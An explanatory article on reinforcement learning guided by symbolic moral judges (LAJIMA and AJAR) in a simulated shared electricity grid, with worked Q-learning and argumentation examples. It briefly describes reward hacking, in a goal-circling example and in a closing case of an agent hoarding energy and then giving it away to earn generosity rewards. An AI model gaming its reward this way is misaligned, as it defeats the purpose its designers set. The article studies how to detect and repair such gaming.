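# Reinforcement learning guided by symbolic moral judgments

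## Q-learning, moral rules and the reasons for combining them

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to give machines ethical principles, or at least a procedure for working through ethical dilemmas. Some of its researchers combine two older techniques, reinforcement learning and symbolic reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number as feedback, and gradually comes to favour actions that bring higher numbers. Symbolic reasoning draws conclusions from rules that a person can read. In the combined systems, a rule-based component judges the agent's actions against stated moral values or norms, and its judgments influence what the agent does. Vishwanath (2024), who reviews work combining reinforcement learning and machine ethics, describes the field as trendy and growing. Nearly all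 of its experiments take place in small simulated worlds, such as arcade games, toy taxis and model electricity networks.

### A neighbourhood that shares its electricity

The running example is one of those worlds, which Rémy Chaput built for a doctoral thesis and describes in *Chapter 3 Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*. A small neighbourhood shares a micro-grid, which has its own source of power, such as a hydroelectric plant, and a connection to the national grid. Every building has solar panels and a battery, so its occupants both produce and consume energy. A learning agent acts for each building. At every step it can take six actions at once, setting how much energy to consume from the micro-grid, store from the micro-grid, consume from the battery, give from the battery to the micro-grid, buy from the national grid and sell to the national grid.

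The buildings differ a great deal in size:

| Building | Most energy per action in one step | Battery capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 2,500 Wh | 500 Wh |
| Office | 14,100 Wh | 2,500 Wh |
| School | 205,000 Wh | 10,000 Wh |

Chaput took the hourly needs of each building type from a public data set of energy use, choosing buildings in Anchorage, where winter heating raises demand. A school can draw about eighty times as much as a household in a single step, so one school that overconsumes can harm its neighbours more than dozens of households that do the same.

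Each agent observes eleven numbers. Some are private to its building, such as the charge in its battery, its recent comfort, and its balance of money earned and spent. Others are shared by all agents: the hour, the energy available in the micro-grid, how equally comfort is distributed, and the share of agents with less than half the median comfort. This split keeps each household's circumstances private from the others.

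Four moral values apply, each with a rule attached:

- Security of supply: an action that improves the building's comfort is moral.
- Affordability: an action that makes the building's occupants pay too much is immoral.
- Inclusiveness: an action that makes comfort more equal across all the buildings is moral.
- Environmental sustainability: an action that avoids buying from or selling to the national grid is moral.

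On a mild afternoon, an agent may satisfy all four values without effort. On a winter evening, when the hydroelectric plant cannot meet demand, buying from the national grid improves comfort but harms sustainability and perhaps affordability. The agent faces a dilemma if no available action is acceptable under every value. Chaput wanted the simulation to include both kinds of situation, and so did not use the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Philosophers devised that case to distinguish killing from letting die. It is poorly suited to training a machine that will mostly face ordinary moral choices without tragic stakes.

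### How the agent learns

The standard mathematical description of such a setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each step. A state is whatever the agent perceives of its situation. "Markov" means that the probability of what comes next depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and learning means improving that rule.

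Nobody tells the agent which action was right. The reward only grades the action it took. A high reward can also mislead, because the action that earned it may lead somewhere poor. The agent therefore tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, with later ones discounted:

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in three steps has a present value of 7.29. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

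Q-learning, the method behind most of the systems in this field, estimates that sum for every pair of state and action. The estimate is the Q-value, Q(s, a): the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. In the simplest version the Q-values sit in a table with one cell per pair. After each step the agent corrects a single cell:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

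Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over all actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the error, the difference between the value stored in the cell and the estimate after one more step of experience. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error the agent corrects in each update.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a household with surplus solar energy at noon has two choices. It can use the energy now, for a reward of 6, or store it, for a reward of 2. Both actions start with a Q-value of 4, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Storing the energy leaves the battery full in the evening, when the best action has a Q-value of 10. Using it leaves the battery empty in the evening, when the best Q-value is 1.

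Storing: 4 + 0.5 · (2 + 0.9 · 10 − 4) = 7.5

Using: 4 + 0.5 · (6 + 0.9 · 1 − 4) = 5.45

After trying each action once, the agent already prefers to store the energy, although using it gave three times the immediate reward. With repetition, the two Q-values approach 11 and 6.9, as long as the evening's values don't change.

But if the agent had tried using the surplus first, that cell would have risen to 5.45, above the unchanged 4 for storing, and an agent that always takes the highest cell would have kept using the surplus forever. This is why learners explore, typically by taking some actions at random. Exploration gives up some reward now for the chance of finding something better. For a finite Markov decision process, Q-learning reaches the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever and the learning rate shrinks in the right way, but real training runs stop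 sooner.

### Values, norms and "counts as"

The reward in Q-learning need not be moral. It could stand for comfort, money or points in a game. The moral part comes from a symbolic judgment, which is a verdict on an action that a program derives from explicit, readable rules or arguments instead of from a trained network. There are two kinds of symbolic judgment.

A moval value is a stated good that an action can support or defeat to some degree. For example, one transfer of energy may make a neighbourhood slightly more equal and another much more so. A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, and an agent either keeps it or breaks it. Alcaraz (2026) makes the same distinction in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a thesis on agents that follow norms, which holds that ethical questions leave room for compromise while compliance is a yes-or-no matter. *Deontically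 Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) builds the distinction into its statement of the problem. The agent keeps its mission, expressed as a reward to maximise, and the task is to find the policy that best serves this mission among those that satisfy the norms.

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar proposed in 2021 giving the agent one reward for praiseworthy actions and a separate negative reward for violations, and having it maximise their sum before pursuing its own task. Chaput, in *Chapter 2 Background knowledge and State of the Art*, objects that a sum lets good deeds offset bad ones. An agent could steal something, give it away as a present, and still receive a total moral reward of zero or more, depending on the weights.

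Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, provides a notation for norms. O(p | q) means that p is obligatory when q holds, F(p | q) that p is forbidden when q holds, and P(p | q) that p is permitted when q holds. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so F(p) is equivalent to O(not p). *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of permission. An action has weak permission when no rule forbids it, and strong permission when an explicit rule makes an exception to a prohibition that would otherwise apply.

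Most norms also use words that no sensor reports. A car's cameras can register a right turn and a distance in metres. They do not register "proceeding" or "unsafe". Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, shows with a traffic example how a second type of rule, the constitutive or "counts-as" norm, bridges the gap:

1. A driver must not proceed at a red light.
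2. A driver may turn right at a red light if it is safe to do so.
3. Turning right counts as proceeding.
4. Moving within 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe.

Suppose a car turns right on red with a cyclist 80 centimetres away. Under rule 3 the turn counts as proceeding, so the prohibition applies. Under rule 4 the turn is unsafe, so the exception in rule 2 does not apply and the car has committed a violation. If the cyclist is 3 metres away, nothing makes the turn unsafe, so the exception cancels the prohibition and the car commits no violation. Without rule 3, a program would not recognise the permission as an exception to the prohibition, because the two use different verbs. Counts-as rules can also have conditions. In an example from Alcaraz, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, provided that the person is not the manager.

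The facts at the bottom of such a chain have to come from the learning environment. A labelled Markov decision process supplies them by adding a function L that attaches to each state the set of simple statements true in it. For example, a January evening in the smart grid with no energy left in the common supply might have the labels "evening" and "shortage". The program can work out the labels as the agent enters a state, so nobody needs to list every state beforehand. Neufeld points out that the rules then need only the labels, not a model of how the environment behaves.

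### Why neither half is enough

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) reviews ways to make agents behave ethically, using a division that goes back to Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005). In a top-down approach, designers write ethical principles as rules for the agent to follow. In a bottom-up approach, the agent learns how to behave from experience, whether from labelled examples or from trial and error. In a hybrid approach, the agent learns while explicit rules guide or constrain it.

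People can read top-down systems, and engineers can sometimes prove that the agent will stay within its limits. But these systems do badly when the merit of an action depends on chance or on what happens hours later. For example, a household that stores energy at noon gives up a little comfort for a gain in the evening. The size of that gain depends on the weather and on every other building, so a rule for storing energy would have to anticipate both.

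Size is another obstacle. If an agent may consume any whole number of watt-hours from 0 to 1,000, it has 1,001 actions. If it may also buy any such amount, Chaput and colleagues calculate, it has 1,001 × 1,001, about a million. Carry the sum on to all six quantities of the smart grid and the count reaches roughly 10¹⁸. A single rule with a threshold can judge any one of those actions in an instant. Picking the best of them is a search problem, and rules offer little help with it. (A plain Q-table fails here as well. Chaput and colleagues get round this with a learning method that groups similar situations and similar actions.)

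Rules can also conflict even when nothing is wrong with their wording. Chaput and colleagues imagine a drone that can intercept only one of two missiles, the first aimed at a hospital and the second at a military site that the country needs for its defence. The rules to protect lives and to protect the defences are compatible in principle, but the drone cannot obey both here, so someone has to specify which takes priority. Fixed rules also do not adapt when social attitudes change or when the agent meets a case that the people who wrote them never considered.

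Reinforcement learning alone can handle chance, delayed effects and, with the right methods, large problems. Its weakness is the reward. In a 2018 design that Chaput and colleagues discuss, Wu and Lin added to the task reward a term for how closely the agent's behaviour resembles that of an average human in a data set. But average humans sometimes drive too fast and act out of spite, and an observer would have to go through the data to find out what the agent is being taught. An agent that meets every moral value halfway can also get the same score as one that fully meets all but one.

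A hand-written reward is not much easier to get right. Neufeld separates two decisions that designers often make without much discussion: when to punish the agent, and how heavily. The first is already hard in the traffic example, which has four rules. Once there are exceptions, priorities, and duties that arise only after another duty has been broken, designers who place punishments by hand soon make mistakes. Neufeld and colleagues add that training on rewards often gives only limited guarantees about the resulting behaviour, and that changing the norms means retraining from scratch. Reward hacking is another problem. The agent satisfies the letter of the reward but misses its purpose, for instance by circling a goal forever to collect points on the way.

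A hybrid system uses symbolic rules to judge actions, and Q-learning to search for good ones and account for their later effects. In *Chapter 7 Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, Chaput explains that the two methods fit well together because Q-values carry the consequences of each rating back to earlier decisions, so whoever writes the rules need only rate the current step. Domain experts and moral philosophers can help write the rules without having to produce a mathematical formula. When the agent games the rules, the designers can find and repair the faulty one.

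This argument shows that the combination is sensible, but not that it works. Only the judge becomes readable, because the trained policy is still a large set of numbers. A clear rule also does not guarantee that the agent has learned to follow it. Chaput presents the smart grid work as a proof of concept, carried out in simulation with values and rules that the designers chose on their own.

### Where the verdict enters

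A moral verdict can reach the learner at three points, and a single decision is enough to compare them. On a winter evening, a household has a full battery while its neighbours are short of energy. Selling the energy to the national grid would earn a task reward of 8, and giving it to the micro-grid would earn 3. For simplicity, suppose the choice affects nothing afterwards, so these rewards are also the Q-values.

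The verdict can become part of the reward. Judges for inclusiveness and sustainability might take 4 points off selling and add 3 to giving. Selling then totals 4 and giving 6, so the agent learns to give. Alcaraz describes a framework of this kind, AJAR, in which a separate judging agent for each moral value scores the action and a formula merges the scores with the task reward. Q-learning itself doesn't need to change. However, a large enough task reward can outweigh the verdict. If the national grid raises its offer until selling brings 12, the totals become 8 for selling and 6 for giving, and the household sells. That may be reasonable for a moral value, but Alcaraz considers it the wrong way to treat a norm.

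A second option is to learn the verdict separately from the reward. Suppose a norm forbids selling to the national grid during a local shortage. The agent keeps its usual table of expected rewards and adds a second table of expected violations for each action. It updates both in the same way, with violations taking the place of reward in the second. Selling now has an expected reward of 8 and one expected violation, while giving energy away has an expected reward of 3 and no expected violations. An agent that accepts no expected violations rules out selling, however much the national grid offers, and picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward. Because the second table also counts future violations, the agent can avoid an action that looks harmless but leads to a violation several steps later.

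The third point of entry comes just before the agent acts. A normative supervisor, a reasoner that checks the available actions against a set of norms, removes selling from the options, and the agent chooses from the rest with its Q-values unchanged. This suits norms that change, since Neufeld and colleagues can swap one set for another without retraining the agent. It is also the most short-sighted of the three approaches if the supervisor examines one action at a time. The household may have emptied its battery at noon without breaking any norm, then reached an evening in which every remaining action breaks one, so the supervisor can only recommend the least bad action. The same reasoner can also work during training. Neufeld used the supervisor from the filtering design to decide when to punish the learner, so the agent received feedback on its actions instead of instructions.

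## Judges that apply logic rules

LAJIMA (Logic-based Agents for JudgIng Morally-embedded Actions) turns moral verdicts into the learner's reward. Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021) presented the approach in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*. Chaput's 2022 thesis, *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*, describes it in full in the chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*. In the smart grid neighbourhood, four judging agents, one for each moral value, rate every learning agent after every step, and the average of their scores is the reward.

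### From numbers to labels

A learning agent works with lists of numbers, but the judge's rules use named facts. After each step, the judge therefore receives the agent's observations and turns each number into a named fact, called a belief. In the thesis's example, the first four numbers, 0.27, 0.23, 0.35 and 0.29, become storage(0.27), comfort(0.23), payoff(0.35) and hour(0.29).

Actions are harder to translate because each one sets six quantities, and one quantity may support a value while another defeats it. LAJIMA splits each action into six symbols and judges them separately. The learner expresses every quantity as a fraction of its building's maximum, so the judge first converts these fractions to watt-hours. For a household with a maximum of 2,500 Wh, a micro-grid consumption of 0.78 becomes consumegrid(1950), and a storage of 0.80 becomes store(2000).

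The rules use a language similar to Prolog, a logic programming language in which ":-" means "if". One of them concerns grid autonomy, a part of environmental sustainability:

`valueSupport(buy_energy(X), "promote_grid_autonomy") :- X <= 100.`

Under one rule, buying at most 100 Wh of energy from the national grid supports grid autonomy. Under a companion rule, buying more defeats it. A component gets the label "immoral" if it defeats the judge's value, "moral" if it supports the value without defeating it, and "neutral" if no rule applies. A household that buys 80 Wh therefore gets a moral label for that component, and one that buys 2,000 Wh gets an immoral label.

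The threshold is 100 instead of 0 because the learner explores by adding random noise to its actions, so it almost never buys exactly nothing (Duval, 2020). In *Judgment of Ethics of Behavior for Learning*, the master's thesis behind the first implementation, Duval estimated that 100 was roughly 5 to 10% of an agent's minimum energy needs, called such choices debatable and suggested discussing them with an expert.

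Chaput's rules use the same 100 Wh threshold for every building, although this is 4% of the most a household can buy in one step and only 0.05% of the most a school can buy. If the noise is added before the conversion to watt-hours, a random change of one percentage point adds 25 Wh to a household's purchase but 2,050 Wh to a school's, so the school would break the rule by accident.

### From labels to a reward

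Each judge turns its labels into a score between 0 and 1:

score = moral labels / (moral labels + immoral labels)

If all the labels are neutral, the score is 0.5. Chaput works through a small case with two judges and an action of three components:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | moral | neutral | neutral | 1 / (1 + 0) = 1 |
| Judge 2 | immoral | immoral | moral | 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3 |

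The reward is the average of the two scores, (1 + 1/3) / 2 = 2/3. Averaging is only one way to combine judges.

The formula excludes neutral labels, so the first judge's single moral label counts for as much as the second judge's three labels together. Pooling all the labels instead would have given 1/2, since two are moral and two are immoral. The judges also disagree about the first component, but the reward does not show this, because it would also have been 2/3 if both judges had given 2/3.

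### What LAJIMA took from Ethicaa

The judges are simplified Ethicaa agents, named after a French research project on ethical autonomous agents. The design comes from Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, who wanted an agent that could both choose its own actions and judge those of others. It does so in four stages:

- The awareness process works out the agent's beliefs about the situation and its desires.
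- The evaluation process finds the actions that are possible and those that would satisfy a desire.
- The goodness process finds the actions that are moral, using moral values and moral rules.
- The rightness process chooses among all of these with a ranked list of ethical principles.

The last two stages reflect a philosophical distinction between the good and the right. Many moral codes hold that stealing is bad, but some philosophers think a starving orphan may rightly steal an apple from a supermarket.

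Cointe and colleagues demonstrate the stages with a small program about Robin Hood, who believes that Paul is the only poor person. He wants to court Marian and steal from the rich. A value rule classes giving as generous, and a moral rule classes generosity towards the poor as moral, so the goodness process counts giving to Paul as moral. Robin's top-ranked principle requires an action that is moral, possible and desired, but no action meets all three conditions. The next principle on his list selects giving to Paul.

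Robin then judges Little John, who has given money to Peter. Robin believes Peter is not poor, so the verdict is "unethical". When the program uses Little John's beliefs instead, including that Peter is poor, the verdict changes to "ethical". Cointe and colleagues call this second judgment partially informed, because the judge knows some of what the judged agent knows. LAJIMA's judges also make partially informed judgments, since they rate an action using the learner's observations.

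LAJIMA keeps only the goodness process. The judge does not need to check whether the action was possible or desirable, because the learner has already acted. LAJIMA also drops the rightness process, which settled conflicts with ranked principles, and uses the average to settle them instead.

Duval, who had limited time during an internship, also simplified the goodness process by writing only two moral rules: whatever supports the value is moral, and whatever defeats it is immoral. In Duval's model, the judges also formed a view of each agent's conduct over time, but in the implementation they judged one step at a time.

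### The case for separate, readable judges

Chaput and colleagues claim several advantages for this design. The judges make the system more accessible to non-programmers, such as regulators. Each judge handles a single value, so its rules stay short and the learner gets feedback from several points of view. Designers can also change the judges and the learners independently.

The best-supported claim is that the judges can be changed separately from the learners. The judges run in JaCaMo, a Java platform for multi-agent programs, while the learners run in Python, and they exchange data through web requests. A configuration file sets when each judge is active. In one of Chaput's scenarios, the affordability judge starts alone and the other three join at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000, with no change to the learners' code. The learners still have to learn new behaviour from the new rewards.

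It is less certain whether people outside AI could follow LAJIMA's rules, and Chaput did not test this with users. The rules resemble those of Mycin, an early medical expert system that Chaput mentions. Mycin could display the rules behind its conclusions, but doctors still found it hard to understand and hard to extend with their own knowledge.

Dividing the work among judges also has the drawback that one value can outweigh another because its judge labels fewer components. This happens when an agent sells energy to the national grid. Under the rules in the thesis's appendix, *Logic-based rules*, selling more than 100 Wh is moral for affordability and immoral for sustainability. The affordability judge labels so few components that the sale raises its score by 1/2. The sustainability judge usually labels four or five, so its score falls by only 1/4 or 1/5. The average of the four judges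 therefore rises, and the agent gets a higher immediate reward for selling, even though no rule ranks affordability above sustainability.

### How finely the rules distinguish actions

The appendix is short enough to work out every score each judge can give. The table omits exact ties and amounts of exactly zero, which exploration noise makes rare.

| Judge | Moral | Immoral | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
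| Affordability | Selling over 100 Wh | Buying over 100 Wh when losses exceed the budget | 0, 1/2, 1 |
| Security of supply | Consuming over 100 Wh when comfort is at least 0.8 | Nothing | 1/2, 1 |
| Environmental sustainability | Buying or selling at most 100 Wh; giving to or consuming from the micro-grid | Buying or selling over 100 Wh; consuming over 100 Wh when over-consumption or waste is high | At most eight values, from 1/5 to 1 |
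| Inclusiveness | Giving when comfort is unequal; buying or consuming from the micro-grid when worse off than others | Selling when comfort is unequal; buying or consuming from the micro-grid when much better off | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 |

In any given situation, an action's immediate reward depends only on whether each of four amounts exceeds 100 Wh: the energy the agent buys, sells, draws from the micro-grid, and draws from its battery. No rule covers storing energy, and giving 1 Wh counts the same as giving 2,000 Wh. The roughly 10¹⁸ possible actions therefore fall into at most sixteen groups, and every action in a group earns the same immediate reward.

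This makes learning harder. Suppose a household cuts its purchases from 2,400 Wh to 150 Wh. This is much more sustainable, but the label stays immoral and the reward does not change. Yet a cut from 101 Wh to 100 Wh can raise the sustainability score by up to a quarter of a point.

The security-of-supply judge has the same weakness. It cannot label anything immoral, so it scores a freezing building at 1/2, and raising comfort from 0.2 to 0.7 does not increase that score. Q-learning can still learn that such a step leads to better rewards later.

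Chaput acknowledges this problem and calls it a poor gradient, meaning that small improvements in behaviour do not produce small increases in reward. A numerical formula measuring distance from the limit would reflect each improvement. One remedy Chaput suggests is fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Coarse labels were not required, since Cointe and colleagues allowed moral valuations to be continuous degrees of goodness.

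The inclusiveness rules have a more serious problem. As printed, none of them has a condition on the amount. Their labels depend on how equal the neighbourhood is and how well off the building is, so in a given situation the agent gets the same inclusiveness score whatever it does. Its actions can affect this score only later, by changing the situation.

The scores are also odd, because a deprived household in an unequal neighbourhood gets a higher score than any household in an equal one. When comfort is equal and nobody is excluded, no rule applies, all the labels are neutral, and every agent gets 1/2. In an unequal neighbourhood, an agent with less than 90% of the general level of comfort gets 3/4.

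Chaput reports that agents trained on inclusiveness alone scored about 0.5, and takes this as a sign that inclusiveness is harder to learn than affordability or security of supply, where agents scored nearly 1. Under the printed rules, however, complete equality also scores 0.5, so the result may not show that inclusiveness is harder to learn.

Some of the rules can never apply, because they require more than half the agents to count as excluded. Chaput's simulator defines an excluded agent as one with less than half the median comfort, and at most half of any group can be below its median. Such errors count partly in favour of readable rules, because anyone who reads the appendix can find them by hand. But they also show that rules can be easy to read individually and still have consequences that their designers did not intend.

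### Rules that examine one component at a time

The rules a judge uses to label a component can refer to the situation and to that component, but not to the other five. Suppose a household buys 500 Wh from the national grid during a shortage and gives 500 Wh to its neighbours. The sustainability judge labels the purchase immoral and the gift moral. No rule can express that the household bought the energy to give it away, or that this makes the purchase more acceptable.

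The separation can also hide bad behaviour. If a household buys 2,000 Wh from the national grid and sells 2,000 Wh back in the same step, the sustainability judge gives it two immoral labels. But if it also consumes 1 Wh from the micro-grid and gives 1 Wh, it normally gets two moral labels as well. Its score is then 1/2, the same as for an action with no moral significance, even though the main point of the value is to avoid exchange with the national grid.

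The rules also refer specifically to buying energy, selling energy and the comfort of buildings, so a care robot or a car would need new symbols, rules and thresholds. Chaput and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave open whether more general moral rules exist. They suggest that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program's behaviour, might eventually provide the missing guarantee that a trained agent follows the rules.

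## Judges that weigh arguments for and against an action

LAJIMA's judges label each part of an action separately, so a judge cannot excuse a purchase because it supplied a gift to the neighbours. AJAR (Argumentation-based Judging Agents for ethical Reinforcement learning) works in the same smart grid but replaces the labels with arguments about the whole action, and one argument can cancel another. *AJAR* (Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues, 2023) presented the framework, and Chaput's *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* explains it at length. Each judging agent still handles one moral value and turns its verdict into a number for the learner.

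### Attack and defence

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, proposed a theory based only on a set of arguments and a list of which attacks which, regardless of the arguments' content. Together, the set and the list form an argumentation graph, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows.

Dung starts from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. Two people from warring countries argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the second's government refuses to recognise his. The second replies that the first's government refuses to recognise his too. These two arguments attack each other, so neither side has won. The first speaker then adds that the second's government is terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. This attacks the reply, and because nobody answers it, the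 original complaint stands.

A few definitions make the idea precise:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if the set attacks every attacker of that argument. The set is then said to defend it.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A set is complete if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
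- The grounded extension is the smallest complete set.

Chaput gives an example about energy with three arguments:

- "Not too much": the agent did not consume too much.
- "Above average": the agent consumed more than the average of all agents.
- "Short supply": the agent had been in short supply for several time steps.

"Above average" attacks "not too much", and "short supply" attacks "above average". To find the grounded extension, the judge starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whatever the current set defends:

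1. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers. "Short supply" has none, so it enters.
2. The only attacker of "not too much" is "above average", which "short supply" attacks. "Not too much" therefore enters as well.
3. Nothing attacks "short supply", so nothing can defend "above average" against it. The set stops growing.

The grounded extension is {"short supply", "not too much"}. The agent consumed more than average, but the earlier shortage excuses this. Without the shortage, "short supply" would be false and the judge would leave it out. "Above average" would then have no attacker, so the extension would include it and exclude "not too much".

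In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, and the grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. In a finite graph, applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, always reaches the grounded extension.

The grounded extension is cautious. Dung shows this with a standard puzzle about Richard Nixon. Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, which suggests that he was not. These two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either one, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are admissible sets that are not contained in any larger admissible set. This graph has two, one for each view of Nixon, so a judge that used them would need some way to choose.

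Chaput chose the grounded extension for two reasons. Every graph has exactly one, so there is no need to choose among several, and an algorithm can find it in time proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks.

Alcaraz warns, however, that it can give undesired results in graphs with mutual attacks, self-attacks or longer cycles, and recommends alternatives such as preferred extensions for such graphs. If a designer lets an argument for an action and an argument against it attack each other, both drop out unless another argument settles the conflict, as in the quarrel about negotiations. The judge then has nothing to count, and the action can get the same score as one with no moral significance.

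### From a graph to a score

The designer of an AJAR judge draws one graph for the judge's moral value and marks each argument in it as for the action, against it or neutral. A neutral argument adds nothing to either count but can attack other arguments. In an example from Alcaraz, "low gas emissions" supports environmental sustainability and "high gas emissions" counts against it. "Not often activated" is neutral but attacks "high gas emissions", since a device that seldom runs does less harm.

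Every argument also has a condition that a program can check. *Argumentation-based reward functions*, a guide from the simulator's publisher, ethicsai, gives the example of an argument that holds when comfort exceeds 0.9. The designer can write the graph in a few lines of Python or draw it in a visual tool that produces the code.

After each step, the judge does the following for every learning agent:

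1. It collects the state of the world, which includes every agent's observations and actions. To keep the conditions short, the program works out quantities such as average comfort in advance.
2. It removes every argument whose condition is false, along with that argument's attacks.
3. It computes the grounded extension of the remaining graph.
4. It counts the arguments for and against the action in that extension.
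5. It converts the two counts into a score.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. If the judge computed the extension first, "short supply" could excuse heavy consumption in a week with no shortage.

Conditions can refer to any part of the action or to several parts at once. A designer could therefore write a neutral argument, "gave away at least as much as it bought", that attacks "bought from the national grid".

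A designer can also give a judge any number of arguments, and so can grade a fault in steps. Chaput describes a graph with separate arguments for consuming 10%, 20% and 30% more than the average. An agent 27% above the average makes two of these arguments true, while an agent 12% above it makes only one true. With a single threshold at 10%, both agents would get the same label.

Comparing a building's consumption with the neighbourhood average is fair only if consumption is measured relative to each building's size or needs. If 20 households, 5 offices and one school all consumed their maximum, the average would be about 12,500 Wh, five times what a household can draw. Measured in watt-hours, a household at its limit would look modest and the school would look greedy whatever it did.

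### Five ways to turn the counts into a number

Chaput's thesis defines five scoring functions. In the formulas, p and c are the numbers of arguments in the grounded extension for and against the action. P and C are the same counts for the designer's whole graph, including arguments that are currently false. M is the largest value of p + c so far.

| Function | Score |
|---|---|
| simple | p / (p + c), or 1/2 if both counts are 0 |
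| diff | p/P − c/C |
| ratio | (p² − c²) / M |
| grad | 0.5 + 0.5 · p/P − 0.5 · c/C |
| offset | (1 + p) / (1 + c), but never more than 1 |

Suppose that M is 5, that the graph has four arguments for the action and three against it, and that the extension contains two of the arguments for it and one of the arguments against it.

simple: 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67

diff: 2/4 − 1/3 = 0.17

ratio: (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.60

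grad: 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.17 = 0.58

offset: (1 + 2) / (1 + 1) = 1.5, which the cap reduces to 1

The numbers are on different scales, so comparing them directly says little. What matters to a learner is whether the score changes when its behaviour does. The next table keeps the same graph and the same M, and varies the counts:

| Arguments in the extension | simple | diff | ratio | grad | offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
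| 4 for, 0 against | 1 | 1 | 3.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 for, 0 against | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 for, 1 against | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1 |
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0 for, 1 against | 0 | −0.33 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0 for, 3 against | 0 | −1 | −1.80 | 0 | 0.25 |

The simple function is LAJIMA's formula with arguments in place of labels. When all the counted arguments are on one side, the score does not depend on how many there are. An agent with two arguments in its favour and none against already has the top score, so two more would not raise it. An agent with only arguments against it gets 0, even if it reduces them from three to one. This can defeat the purpose of grading a fault in steps. If a graph contains only the three arguments about consuming 10%, 20% and 30% too much, an agent that consumes 12% too much and one that consumes 35% too much both get 0.

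Offset distinguishes one fault from three, but it gives the full score whenever an action has at least as many arguments for it as against it. The example graph allows 20 pairs of counts, and 14 of them score 1, including the pair in which both counts are zero. An agent that does nothing good and nothing bad therefore has no reason to improve, and a high average under offset means less than the same average under grad.

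Diff and grad preserve the most detail, each giving 19 different scores to the 20 pairs. They rank actions identically because grad is half of diff, plus 0.5. The only two pairs that share a score are the one with no arguments and the one with every argument on both sides.

Their weakness is that the totals they divide by include every argument in the graph, even false ones. If one argument applies when comfort is between 70% and 90% and another when it is above 90%, the two can never be true together, so no agent can reach the top score. The weight of each argument also depends on how many others the designer wrote. If the designer adds a fifth argument for the action and it is false, the agent with two arguments for and one against drops from 0.58 to 0.53 under grad, although its behavior has not changed.

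Chaput designed ratio to avoid unreachable scores by dividing by M, the largest number of arguments that the judge has counted together. But M can grow during training. When M is 3, the action with two arguments for and one against scores 1, and when M rises to 5, the same action scores 0.6. The learner's Q-values then mix rewards from before and after the change. Ratio also gives 0 whenever the two counts are equal, so a heavily disputed action can get the same score as one that raises no arguments.

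ethicsai's *Source code for ajar.judgment* contains two further complications. The program keeps a single M for all judges that use ratio, so a value with a large graph can lower the scores of a value with a small one. And grad returns 0.5 for every action if the graph has no arguments for or no arguments against. The graph with three arguments about excess consumption would therefore teach the learner nothing under grad either, unless the designer added at least one argument in favour.

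### Repairing a reward with a new argument

Attacks are especially useful when a learner finds a way to earn undeserved rewards. Chaput imagines an agent that hoards energy at one step and gives it away at the next, when the judge rewards its generosity. Its rewards might alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. A designer who looks only at these numbers can tell that something is wrong, but not what. By also checking which arguments were in the extension at each step, the designer can see that "stored too much energy" appears with the low rewards and "gave a lot of energy" with the high ones.

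In AJAR's software, each judge stores which arguments were in the extension at the last step and the proportion of all steps in which each argument was in it, according to ethicsai's *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*. The proportions alone would not reveal the hoarding, since they do not show the order of events. They also do not distinguish an argument that was false from one that was true but defeated. To find a pattern like this one, a designer has to save the record for each step.

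The designer repairs the reward by adding an argument, "stored a lot at the previous step", that attacks "has given energy". When the agent gives away energy it has just stored, the new argument keeps the praise out of the extension. The designer doesn't have to rewrite the condition for praising gifts, and other gifts still earn the same reward.

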